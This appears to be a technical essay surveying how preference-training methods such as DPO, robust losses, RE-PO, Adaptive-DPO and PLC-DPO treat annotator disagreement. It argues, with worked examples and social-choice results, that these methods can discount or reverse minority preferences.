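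Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, reach a similar result for people who choose with some randomness and are more consistent when they care more. In one of their examples, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose a large amount. If that amount is 10, the average person is worse off by 2.3. But 51% of labels still favour the option, because the 70% choose it 73% of the time and the others almost never do. Training with the ordinary loss therefore leads to recommending the option.

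For normally distributed comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that ordinary training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences that gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable. They write that the influence of people with very strong preferences falls to zero, but under the formula it only levels off, because the weight shrinks about as fast as the preference grows. This agrees with the percentile picture, in which nobody can contribute more than the top rank.

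### Three responses and two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators rank response A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Adding up each response's win rates against the other two gives A 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so the ordinary loss puts B first. A loss that treats every majority preference as certain puts A first, though 40% of annotators rank it last.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Fitted by the ordinary loss | Fitted when majorities go to certainty |
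|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1 |

With one score per response, the ordinary loss can't match all three shares. The best fit gives A a 42% chance of beating B even though 60% of the labels chose A, so the majority's labels are the ones with a negative margin on that pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, this small gap in scores multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21.

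Everyone ranks B first or second. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda typically ranks broadly acceptable responses like this above polarizing ones. They also mention the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

At their default settings, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO rank A first, B second and C third. This is the 60% group's own ranking, so the other 40%'s labels don't change the result. Dr. DPO's default objective adds up agreement with the labels, weighting each pair by the size of its majority's lead. The ranking A, B, C matches the majority on all three pairs, with leads of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, for a total of 1.4. The ranking B, A, C totals only 1.2. Voting theorists call this the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If training starts from equal scores, B leads at first because its unanimous win over C gives the strongest push,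 and A overtakes it later, so a developer who stops early could still end up with B first.

Some robust losses preserve the order. rDPO and cDPO each apply one linear formula to every share, which changes the gaps between the responses' total win rates but not their order. Under rDPO, a response's total win rate $T$ against two rivals becomes $(T - 2\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so B stays first for flip rates below 0.2, where the fit exists. Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 1$ also keeps B narrowly ahead.

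Developers who reduce each pair to its majority vote before fitting rank A first even without a robust loss. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Here A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none.

B may not be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a nearly identical case, with shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, in which the majority cares intensely about its favourite. Average utility is 6 for that response and 2.8 for the compromise, yet Borda picks the compromise. With the same shares, B would be better if the 60% barely preferred A to B and the 40% detested A, and the labels don't distinguish between these cases.

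### Sampling and cycles

The example assumes that annotators compare all three pairs equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model's solution depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. In this example, if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the ordinary loss puts A first instead of B. It also puts A first if the dataset leaves out C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

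This matters because the candidates usually come from a language model, which tends to produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates can change the scores that Bradley–Terry fitting gives to other responses. If the set contained four copies of A instead of one, A would have a higher Borda count than B.

The example also assumes that the majorities agree with some ranking, but they might not. If three equal groups rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no ranking satisfies all three majorities. A loss that pushes every majority towards certainty has to override one of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that without such a cycle, one response always beats every other by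 majority. This response is called the Condorcet winner, and in the earlier example it is A.

### One label per pair

Each pair usually has only one label, so the training data can't show a 60–40 split on any pair. The model assigns a label low probability by generalizing from other pairs that look similar.

Suppose 20% of annotators want detailed answers. If they ask the same sorts of questions as everybody else, one label in five on those questions favours detail, and nothing in the text shows which one. The model gives each of these labels a probability of about 0.2, which a default robust loss then pushes towards zero. Now suppose the same people write their own prompts in a recognizable technical style and supply 70% of the labels on prompts of that kind. The model can learn from the wording that most labels on these prompts favour detail. If it learns this early enough, a robust loss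 will push the probability of those labels towards one and that of the other 30% towards zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this effect by accident. They wanted to study hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness data, where annotators applied one of two criteria. But most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness half were innocent requests. Models trained on both halves learned to distinguish the two types of prompt and apply the matching criterion. To hide the context, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful response on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness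 labels.

Some evidence suggests that a general reward model assigns low probability to many minority labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that takes a minority group's labels and removes those that a general reward model already predicts, which leaves between a third and a half of them. The method trains on the remaining labels because they contain what is specific to the group, whereas a robust loss applied to the same general model would discount them. These labels must also include many of the group's misclicks, which neither the filter nor the loss can distinguish from real disagreement.

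Generalization can even override a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that under the ordinary loss, and under a broad class of convex losses, the best-fitting model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends this result to polynomial scores of any fixed degree and to small neural networks.

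Their explanation is that the model has limited capacity to separate scores, and most of it goes to frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses. The model can then reverse a unanimous preference about some rare, subtle difference. Every annotator's label for that comparison would have a negative margin, so a redescending loss would treat the consensus as a cluster of errors. The proofs assume fixed features or a small network, so they don't show how often this happens in a large language model. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that, for weighted-sum scores, spreading comparisons evenly can prevent the problem, so it depends partly on what data the developer collects.

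### Whether one policy must choose

A developer could reply that a deployed model has to give some answer, and the majority's answer is the natural one. Research on social choice, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences, partly supports this reply.

Ge and colleagues test for pairwise majority consistency, which requires a method to output a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if one exists. In the example, that ranking is A, B, C. The ordinary loss fails the test, and the default robust losses pass. Ge and colleagues also show that when scores are weighted sums of features, any method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes override a unanimous preference. They construct a different rule that satisfies majority consistency and respects unanimous preferences, but it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a dataset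 with one label per pair doesn't record that directly.

Aouad and colleagues go further and recommend a majority-following loss as a remedy for ignoring strong preferences. Their sign estimator counts how often the model's ranking contradicts a label, and they use a smooth approximation of this count for training. Apart from a sharpness setting, the approximation is the loss $1-s$, which has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at its default setting. They prove that if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair always favours the response with the higher average utility. They also used a language model to simulate 200 people, each based on a real person's survey answers. The ordinary reward model contradicted the group's average utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption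 exactly, so the estimator can still help when the assumption is only approximately true.

The Pell Grant case is far from symmetric, though, and the majority there favours the option that is worse on average. The sign estimator would also fail on the example in which 30% of people lose 10, because 51% of the labels still favour the option.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such failures can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more reliable choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

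$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited data. At $\kappa = 5$, where people choose correctly 99% of the time when the stakes are highest, $D$ is about 2.5.

The proof uses a more extreme version of the Pell Grant case. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a tiny benefit from every answer except the special one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50–50. The labels then look like coin flips, so training with any loss, robust or not, can't identify the answer that matters.

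Ordinary RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. Without a constraint keeping the model near its reference, their distortion can reach about $\kappa$, twice the limit, when $\kappa$ is large, and it never exceeds $D^2$. With that constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average, attains $D$ in both settings.

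When there is a Condorcet winner and no constraint, Nash learning always picks that response. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO also pick it at their default settings if the model can fit freely, because raising the winner's score improves the fit on every pair that includes it. In these cases they share the guarantee. In the A/B/C example, the method with the best worst-case average utility and the robust losses all pick A, the last choice of 40% of the people. Picking A is therefore defensible as a bet on average utility, but the guarantee covers only that average and does not protect the 40%.

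A single policy could also vary its answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes policies that reflect the share of the population behind each response. Doing so gives up pairwise majority consistency at every finite setting of the method.

More importantly, one policy can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that chatbots with user accounts already have information about their users. They train a single policy that uses each person's group memberships, and the training needs only one comparison per person. The policy's distortion relative to the best fixed policy for each group approaches the limit $D$ for all groups at once, including overlapping ones. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches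 1, which means almost no loss.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one answer for all. In the A/B/C example, a policy that could recognize the two groups would give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, so everyone would get their first choice. The method can't improve on the old limit when the available information is unrelated to people's preferences. It also requires each user's group memberships in training and in use, but pooled preference data often leave out who the annotators were.

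## Methods that rate annotators or reverse their labels

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for inferring true answers and observers' error rates together, and later researchers extended it to pairwise comparisons. Recent preference-training methods that build on this idea can train the model on the reverse of an improbable label, whereas Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO at most remove the label's influence.

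### Estimating an annotator's reliability

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every pair has a single noise-free preference, the label annotators would give if they made no errors. The reliability of annotator $k$, written $\eta_k$, is the probability that their label matches this preference. Nobody observes either one, so the method estimates both by expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps.

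The expectation step computes the probability $c$ that a label is correct. As before, $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$c = \frac{s\,\eta_k}{s\,\eta_k + (1-s)(1-\eta_k)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} c = m + \operatorname{logit} \eta_k.$$

The second form adds the margin to a term for the annotator's reliability. A reliability of 0.9 contributes about 2.2, so a label from such an annotator counts as probably wrong when its margin is below −2.2.

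The maximization step trains the model on each label with weight $c$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-c$,

$$\ell = -c\,\log s - (1-c)\log(1-s),$$

and resets each annotator's reliability to the average $c$ of the labels they gave. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the reliabilities after every small batch of data, moving each one a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

Suppose the model gives a dissenting label a probability of 0.05 and the annotator's reliability starts at 0.9. The label's weight is then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. If the model gives all of this annotator's labels the same probability, their reliability also falls to 0.32, and the next weight is 0.02. The other 98% of the training signal goes to the response the annotator rejected.

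Cao and colleagues write that a weight near zero turns the direction of training around. A low weight isn't enough for that. The two parts of the loss combine into a push of

$$c - s = \frac{(2\eta_k-1)\,s(1-s)}{\eta_k s + (1-\eta_k)(1-s)},$$

which is positive whenever reliability is above one half. In the example, the label's first push is 0.27 in its own favour, against 0.95 under DPO. The second is −0.03. So dissenting labels keep some influence until their annotator's reliability drops below one half, and after that they count as evidence for the other side.

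The same expression appeared earlier as the weight of the flip-model likelihood. RE-PO fits that likelihood and learns a separate flip rate, $1-\eta_k$, for each annotator.

### A consistent minority

In a hypothetical dataset of pairs like the necklace example, the same 80 annotators always pick the short response and the same 20 always pick the long one. Every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9. The model initially rates both responses equally and can fit the pairs freely. The two steps then proceed as follows.

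| Round | Reliability of the 20 | Model's probability for the short response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By the fifth round, the method rates 80 people as always right and 20 as always wrong, which fits the labels perfectly under its own assumptions. After it reverses the 20 labels, all 100 favour the short response. A 60–40 split gives the same result about three rounds later.

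These labels would be exactly as likely if the long response were the true preference, with the 20 who chose it always right and the other 80 always wrong. The method treats the 80 as right because its starting estimate of every annotator's accuracy is above one half, which favors the larger group.

Real annotators agree with each other on many pairs, so few would fall that far. If the model gives an annotator's labels a probability of 0.95 when they agree with it and 0.05 when they don't, an annotator who dissents on 20% of pairs settles at a reliability of 0.83, and each dissenting label has a gradient of 0.16. For one who dissents on 10%, the reliability is 0.94 and the gradient is 0.42. Giving frequent dissenters less weight makes sense if their dissents are slips, because a careless person's odd labels deserve less trust than a careful person's. But if the dissents are considered preferences,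 the people who differ most from the majority have the least influence per label.

Each annotator also gets only one reliability score. An annotator whose score falls for preferring long answers has less influence on every other question, including factual questions they may be excellent at judging.

### How the paper describes disagreement

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, was frank about this. Its abstract called human preferences pluralistic, and its introduction described structured disagreement as "functionally equivalent to noise". In the abstract published at the ICLR conference in 2026, *RE-PO* no longer mentions pluralism. It attributes label noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and adversarial or low-effort feedback. The new wording describes a narrower problem, but the algorithm has no way of restricting itself to it. A person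 with a different criterion and a person who isn't paying attention both lose reliability when their labels have negative margins. (Inconsistent instructions are an awkward case anyway, because an annotator who followed one may have labelled with perfect care.)

Huang, Zong and colleagues take the same view in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that DPO treats pairs with high annotator disagreement like unanimous ones, and they describe the labels on the high-disagreement pairs as inconsistent supervision.

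### One virtual annotator

The main experiments don't estimate individual annotators' reliability. The two datasets don't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They justify this by noting that a pool of annotators behaves like a single annotator with the pool's average reliability. That is correct for the overall share of wrong labels. For the 80 and 20 above, the average is 0.8, or a flip rate of 20%, and the flip model again implies that everyone prefers the short response.

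With a single annotator, the data often can't determine the annotator's reliability, because several flip rates fit an 80–20 split equally well. If we run EM on the necklace pair alone, the result depends on the starting reliability. The fitted probability is about 0.81 with a starting reliability of 0.99, 0.85 with 0.9, and 0.88 with 0.75.

The paper proves that the reliability estimate converges to the true value from any starting point. The proof holds the model fixed and assumes that it already matches the true preference distribution, but achieving that match is the hard part. In the paper's experiments, the starting value mattered a good deal. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers, one model had a length-corrected win rate of 35.5% when reliability started at 0.9, and about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

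That 35.5% compares with 28.5% for plain DPO, 28.1% for rDPO and 30.1% for Hölder-DPO. On a larger base model, the method raised DPO's score from 40.8% to 44.1%. The paper prints two of the labels that the method discounts most, and both look like real mistakes. In one case, the prompt asks for a single category number and nothing else. The response labelled as preferred gives the right number but then invents several more exercises and answers them, some wrongly. The other response gives the number and a short explanation. The method gives this label a 0.037 probability of being correct.

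Cao and colleagues estimated individual reliabilities on MultiPref, a set of human comparisons that identifies its 227 annotators. Their method also improved on DPO there, by 3.0 points on one base model and 4.4 on the other. Most reliabilities ended near 1, with a persistent tail of much lower ones. The researchers call the annotators in the tail noisy and also describe their labels as systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences. Only the second description follows from the calculation. In a separate test, the researchers added random flips to copies of a dataset, and the method recovered the error rates closely. This shows that the method can measure carelessness when it is the only source of disagreement.

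### Minority tastes in images

Researchers working on image generators have been more explicit about what their methods suppress. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the unusual labels in image datasets into two groups. The first is errors from laziness or misunderstanding, as when an annotator preferred the plainly worse of two pictures of the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. The second is what they call valid but niche preferences, which come from cultural differences, stylistic leanings and personal taste. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, aims to reduce the influence of both groups on training.

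Their example of a niche preference is a pair of fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. They asked 25 people of different ages and genders which was better, and 18 chose the left-hand image and 7 the right-hand one. The label in the dataset favours the right-hand image. If the method works as intended, it would therefore discount a label that more than a quarter of those people agreed with.

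To find such labels, Adaptive-DPO compares the model being trained with a running average of its own earlier weights. Let $h_i$ be the margin under version $i$, before scaling by $\beta$. The method computes two quantities for each label,

$$b = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_i\,\sigma(\rho h_i), \qquad v = \operatorname{variance}_i(h_i),$$

where $\rho$ is a scaling constant, and multiplies them to get a score $u = b\,v$. The label's weight in the loss is $1/(1+k_1u)$, with $k_1$ set to 10 or 1 depending on the image model. A second adjustment raises the margin that the loss demands on labels with low scores, which pushes the model to be more certain where it already agrees with the annotator.

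Zhang, Liu and colleagues call $b$ intra-annotator confidence and $v$ inter-annotator stability, but they compute both entirely from versions of one model. The "inter-annotator" variation is the change in the model's margin during training. This variation could be zero for a pair that sharply divides people, and it could be high for a pair that everyone agrees on because the model hasn't learned that pair yet.

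Because the two terms are multiplied, the score lowers a label's weight only when the model disagrees with the label and its predictions are still changing. If the two versions give margins of −0.3 and −0.7, then with $\rho = 15$ and $k_1 = 10$ the weight falls to about 0.56. If both give −0.5, the variance is zero and the label keeps its full weight, although the average margin is the same. Settled disagreements are therefore not downweighted, which is roughly the reverse of what a redescending loss does.

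Adaptive-DPO performs well on the paper's measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO raised the average ImageReward score, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image, from −0.15 to 0.16, and Adaptive-DPO raised it to 0.43. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, DPO's score fell to −0.05 and Adaptive-DPO's to 0.31, still above DPO's score on the original labels. The gain on the larger SDXL model was small (0.95 against 0.87). On the smaller model with the original labels, rDPO scored 0.20, only slightly better than DPO. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that minority preferences can't be treated as ordinary label noise.

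But each of their measures gives an image a single score meant to stand for everyone. If 18 people like one style and 7 like another, a model that produces only the first style will score best, so we can't tell from the results whether the 7 lost anything. The researchers also trained DPO on labels decided by a vote among the human label and four such automatic scores, and this model reached an ImageReward score of 0.32. Moving the labels towards average taste can therefore produce a good part of the improvement.

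In a supplement, Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that subjectivity is mostly a problem for images, because preferences about text follow simpler criteria such as length or accuracy. The necklace question and the 30% disagreement rate reported in *Diverging Preferences* suggest otherwise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also concede that right and wrong can be hard to define for subjective pairs, and say they aim to find the label more consistent with the general public, which is a fair description of their method. In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues similarly count "individual preference pairs" as noise in image data, alongside mislabelled pairs.

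### Sorting labels into clean, flipped and tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility to correct and reversed labels, which is that the pair gives no good reason to prefer either response. The method estimates which case applies from the margin alone, without any information about annotators.

It first standardizes the margin, subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. With $z$ for the result, the three weights are proportional to

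$$\text{clean: } \pi_c\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flipped: } \pi_f\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tied: } \pi_t\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and the default settings are $\tau_1 = 0.55$ and $\tau_2 = 1.15$. The clean share of a label weights the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped share weights the DPO loss on the reversed label, and the tied share weights a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. A final step blends the result with plain DPO and gives plain DPO more weight when none of the three cases stands out.

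On a dataset of necklace pairs, with a model that has already learned the 80–20 split, each majority label has $z = 0.5$ and each minority label has $z = -2$. This calculation assumes equal starting weights because the paper omits the real ones. At full strength, the method uses 84% of each minority label's training signal to reinforce the short response. Across all 100 labels, the short response gets the equivalent of 84 votes, the long one gets 8, and a tie gets 8. The fitted probability settles at 0.84. This is milder than Dr. DPO or Hölder-DPO at their defaults, because standardizing stops growth in the margins from causing further growth. On a dataset of 60–40 pairs, the fitted probability is almost the same, at 0.85, so the method largely erases the difference between a narrow majority and a broad one.

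Standardizing also has a drawback. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a label with a margin of 1 has $z = -1$. The model gives this label a 73% chance, but under the same assumptions, about 70% of the label's training signal goes to its reverse.

Cho and colleagues compared six robust methods with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. On average, PLC-DPO's responses beat DPO's 60.5% of the time. A method labelled rDPO came second with 55.5%, but it may not be the rDPO discussed above, because the paper's list of baselines cites a work on length bias for it. Dr. DPO won 50.3% of the time and ROPO 46.7%. RE-PO won 49.2%, so in these tests it did no better than DPO, the loss it is meant to improve.

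The win rates behind the average varied widely by dataset. PLC-DPO won 60.7% on one dataset and 74.3% on another, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on the remaining two, which the paper describes as already comparatively clean. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those two, its win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%, so it clearly helps when many labels are wrong. A reward model judged nearly all of these comparisons. On a smaller sample judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.8% of the time on one benchmark and 61.3% on another.

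### How well the margin detects disagreement

Because the method reverses labels, it matters whether it reverses the right ones. The paper's main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| What the score should pick out | Score used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels (20% of the data) | Flip weight | 0.731 |
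| "Hard-pair" flips, 5% | Flip weight | 0.293 |
| "Hard-pair" flips, 20% | Flip weight | 0.493 |
| "Hard-pair" flips, 30% | Flip weight | 0.592 |
| Pairs with exactly equal quality scores | Tie weight | 0.619 |
| Pairs with exactly equal quality scores | Flip weight | 0.659 |
| Labels that a separate reward model disputes | Flip weight | 0.779 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 on the flipped labels and 0.197 on the rest. The detection score of 0.731 is useful, but it means that an untouched label gets a higher flip weight than a flipped one about one time in four. Detection was much worse for flips on what the paper calls hard pairs. At a rate of 5%, the flipped labels received less flip weight than the others, 0.074 against 0.275, and the method rated "flipped" as the most likely case for 26% of all labels. Cho and colleagues say these figures shouldn't count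 as accuracy, because the untouched labels contain natural errors. That's reasonable, but natural errors would have to be very common to explain a score well below chance.

The highest figure also needs some care. A separate reward model disagreed with the label on 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered pairs, and the flip weight predicted fairly well which ones. The same reward model judged the main contests, so reversing the labels it disputes should raise the win rate whether or not those labels were mistakes.

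To test the tie state against human disagreement, the researchers used a model trained on other data to score 10,461 MultiPref pairs, each labeled by several people. The average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs where the annotators were unanimous and 0.090 where they diverged. Where a tie was the most common answer, it was 0.100. Cho and colleagues had hoped for this order, and with groups this large it isn't due to chance. They present it as evidence that the tie state captures human disagreement.

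However, the averages are very close, and the paper gives no AUROC for this test. As a rough guide, in its test with equal-quality pairs, the average tie weight was 0.094 on the tied pairs and 0.084 on the others, and the AUROC was 0.619. The gap between divergent and unanimous MultiPref pairs is about the same size. If the weights are spread out about as much in both tests, a divergent pair would get a higher tie weight than a unanimous pair only about 60% of the time, so a developer couldn't use the weights to decide which individual labels to protect.

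The tie state is also a poor fit for disagreement in principle. It responds to a margin near zero, which can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that opposing preferences cancel out. When the model clearly favours one response, a minority label for the other has a strongly negative margin, so the method counts it as flipped. Even on pairs of equal quality, the average flip weight (0.194) was twice the tie weight. With equal starting weights, the tie state can never outweigh both of the others, because its weight shrinks on both sides of zero while either the clean or the flipped weight grows. Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

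### Self-confirmation

RE-PO, Adaptive-DPO and PLC-DPO all assess labels using the predictions of the model they are training. This can become self-confirming, because the labels that count early on shape the predictions that determine which labels count later. A redescending loss has a mild form of the problem, since a label with little weight can't do much to change the model's prediction. Reversal makes the problem worse, because a label judged to be wrong then counts as evidence for the opposite preference. In the five rounds of EM above, for example, the model's first estimate for the short response was only 0.74, and the dissenters' own labels helped raise it to 1.

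In PLC-DPO the starting point can decide the outcome. Take the dataset of 60–40 pairs again. If the model favours the majority's response when corrections begin, the fitted probability settles at 0.85. If it happens to favour the minority's response, the method mostly reverses the majority's labels, and the probability settles at 0.25. (Both figures again assume equal starting weights and full correction strength.)

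Cho and colleagues discuss this risk and offer several safeguards. The margin is always measured relative to a frozen reference model. Within a single update, the model can't reduce its loss by changing how the method sorts a label. The method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, then introduces corrections gradually and limits them when the weights are inconclusive. In the main runs, the first fifth of training accounted for 1.9% of all correction. Without the warm-up and the confidence check, the average win rate was 48.9%, worse than DPO. On data with 20% of labels flipped, extending the plain DPO phase to 30% of training left flip detection about the same (0.734) and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

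These results suggest that the safeguards work against accidents early in training. They do so by protecting the majority's view. Training first with plain DPO moves the model towards the preference in most labels, so corrections start from that preference. This is the right starting point if the other labels are random flips. Adaptive-DPO relies on the same tendency, and its paper cites earlier findings that models learn the common pattern in their labels before the exceptions.

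In the admissions chatbot example, 80% of the feedback favours leaving out the Pell Grant. A longer warm-up would teach the model that pattern more thoroughly, so the low-income students' labels would look more like errors when the corrections began. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model can give high confidence to wrong labels, though they say they saw no sign of this in their experiments. Cho and colleagues likewise note that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. Both warnings concern a model that starts out wrong about what most people want, but the chatbot would reverse the students' labels even though it was right about that from the beginning.

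## What disagreement in preference datasets consists of

If nearly all dissenting labels were mistakes, discounting or reversing them would do little harm. Zhang and colleagues, the source of the necklace example, provide the most detailed evidence of what these labels reflect.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that have several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. They could choose either response or call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

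By one count, 189 people from Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, labelled MultiPref, though the RE-PO paper gives 227. About 1,000 US-based crowdworkers labelled HelpSteer2. Both groups were fluent in English, so neither dataset provides much evidence about disagreement between countries.

A pair counts as divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divergent. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

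Most of the disagreement between annotators was not visible in the first release of HelpSteer2, which left out the pairs with high disagreement and gave only the mean of the annotators' scores. Zhang and colleagues put those pairs back. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the release gave only means, and argues that developers should publish each annotator's preferences. A later update to HelpSteer2 added the individual scores.

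High rates of divergence don't prove that people really disagree. Suppose everyone has the same preference on every pair, but each annotator reverses 10% of their labels by accident. Four annotators would then give the same label only 66% of the time, so 34% of pairs would look divergent. An error rate of about 12% would produce the 39% divergence found in MultiPref. These figures ignore ties and the strength of preferences. Someone has to read the pairs to learn more about how much of the divergence is real disagreement.

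### Reasons for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen divergent pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
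| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can fall into several categories, so each column adds up to about 160%. In a typical format case, both responses compare the hot pots of two Chinese cities, but one goes feature by feature in a numbered list and the other puts each city under its own heading. In a complexity case, both responses explain Schrödinger's cat, but only one brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

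The study concludes that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. To check the categories, three of the researchers each coded 50 new pairs from both datasets. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, a frequency of 14% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

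The errors in the last row are in the responses, not the labels. Some annotators miss a false statement, and others notice it but consider it minor. An annotator who missed it would probably withdraw the label once somebody pointed it out, so this category likely contains many mislabels.

The taxonomy has no category for misclicks or careless reading, and the coders worked from the text of each pair without asking annotators for their reasons. Since most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or format, the coders could easily have attributed a slip to verbosity. Coding some unanimous pairs as well would have shown how often such differences occur without causing disagreement, but the researchers coded only divergent pairs. The 75% is therefore the share of disagreements for which a sensible reason exists, whether or not that reason moved the dissenting annotator.

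### Reward models on divergent pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. If a model had learned where people disagree, it would give similar scores to the two responses in a divergent pair.

The models scored two responses only slightly closer together, if at all, when annotators disagreed about which was better. One model that predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a preference and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, and much smaller, 0.86, on pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

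The researchers also tested whether a small gap in scores could pick out the strongly divergent pairs. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for every ordinary reward model, including two large public ones, so guessing would have worked slightly better. Training on every annotator's label, instead of the majority vote, made the models less confident overall but no better at this task. (Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better.)

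An ordinary reward model assigns about the same margin to a considered minority preference on a contested pair as to a labeling mistake on a pair that annotators otherwise agree on.

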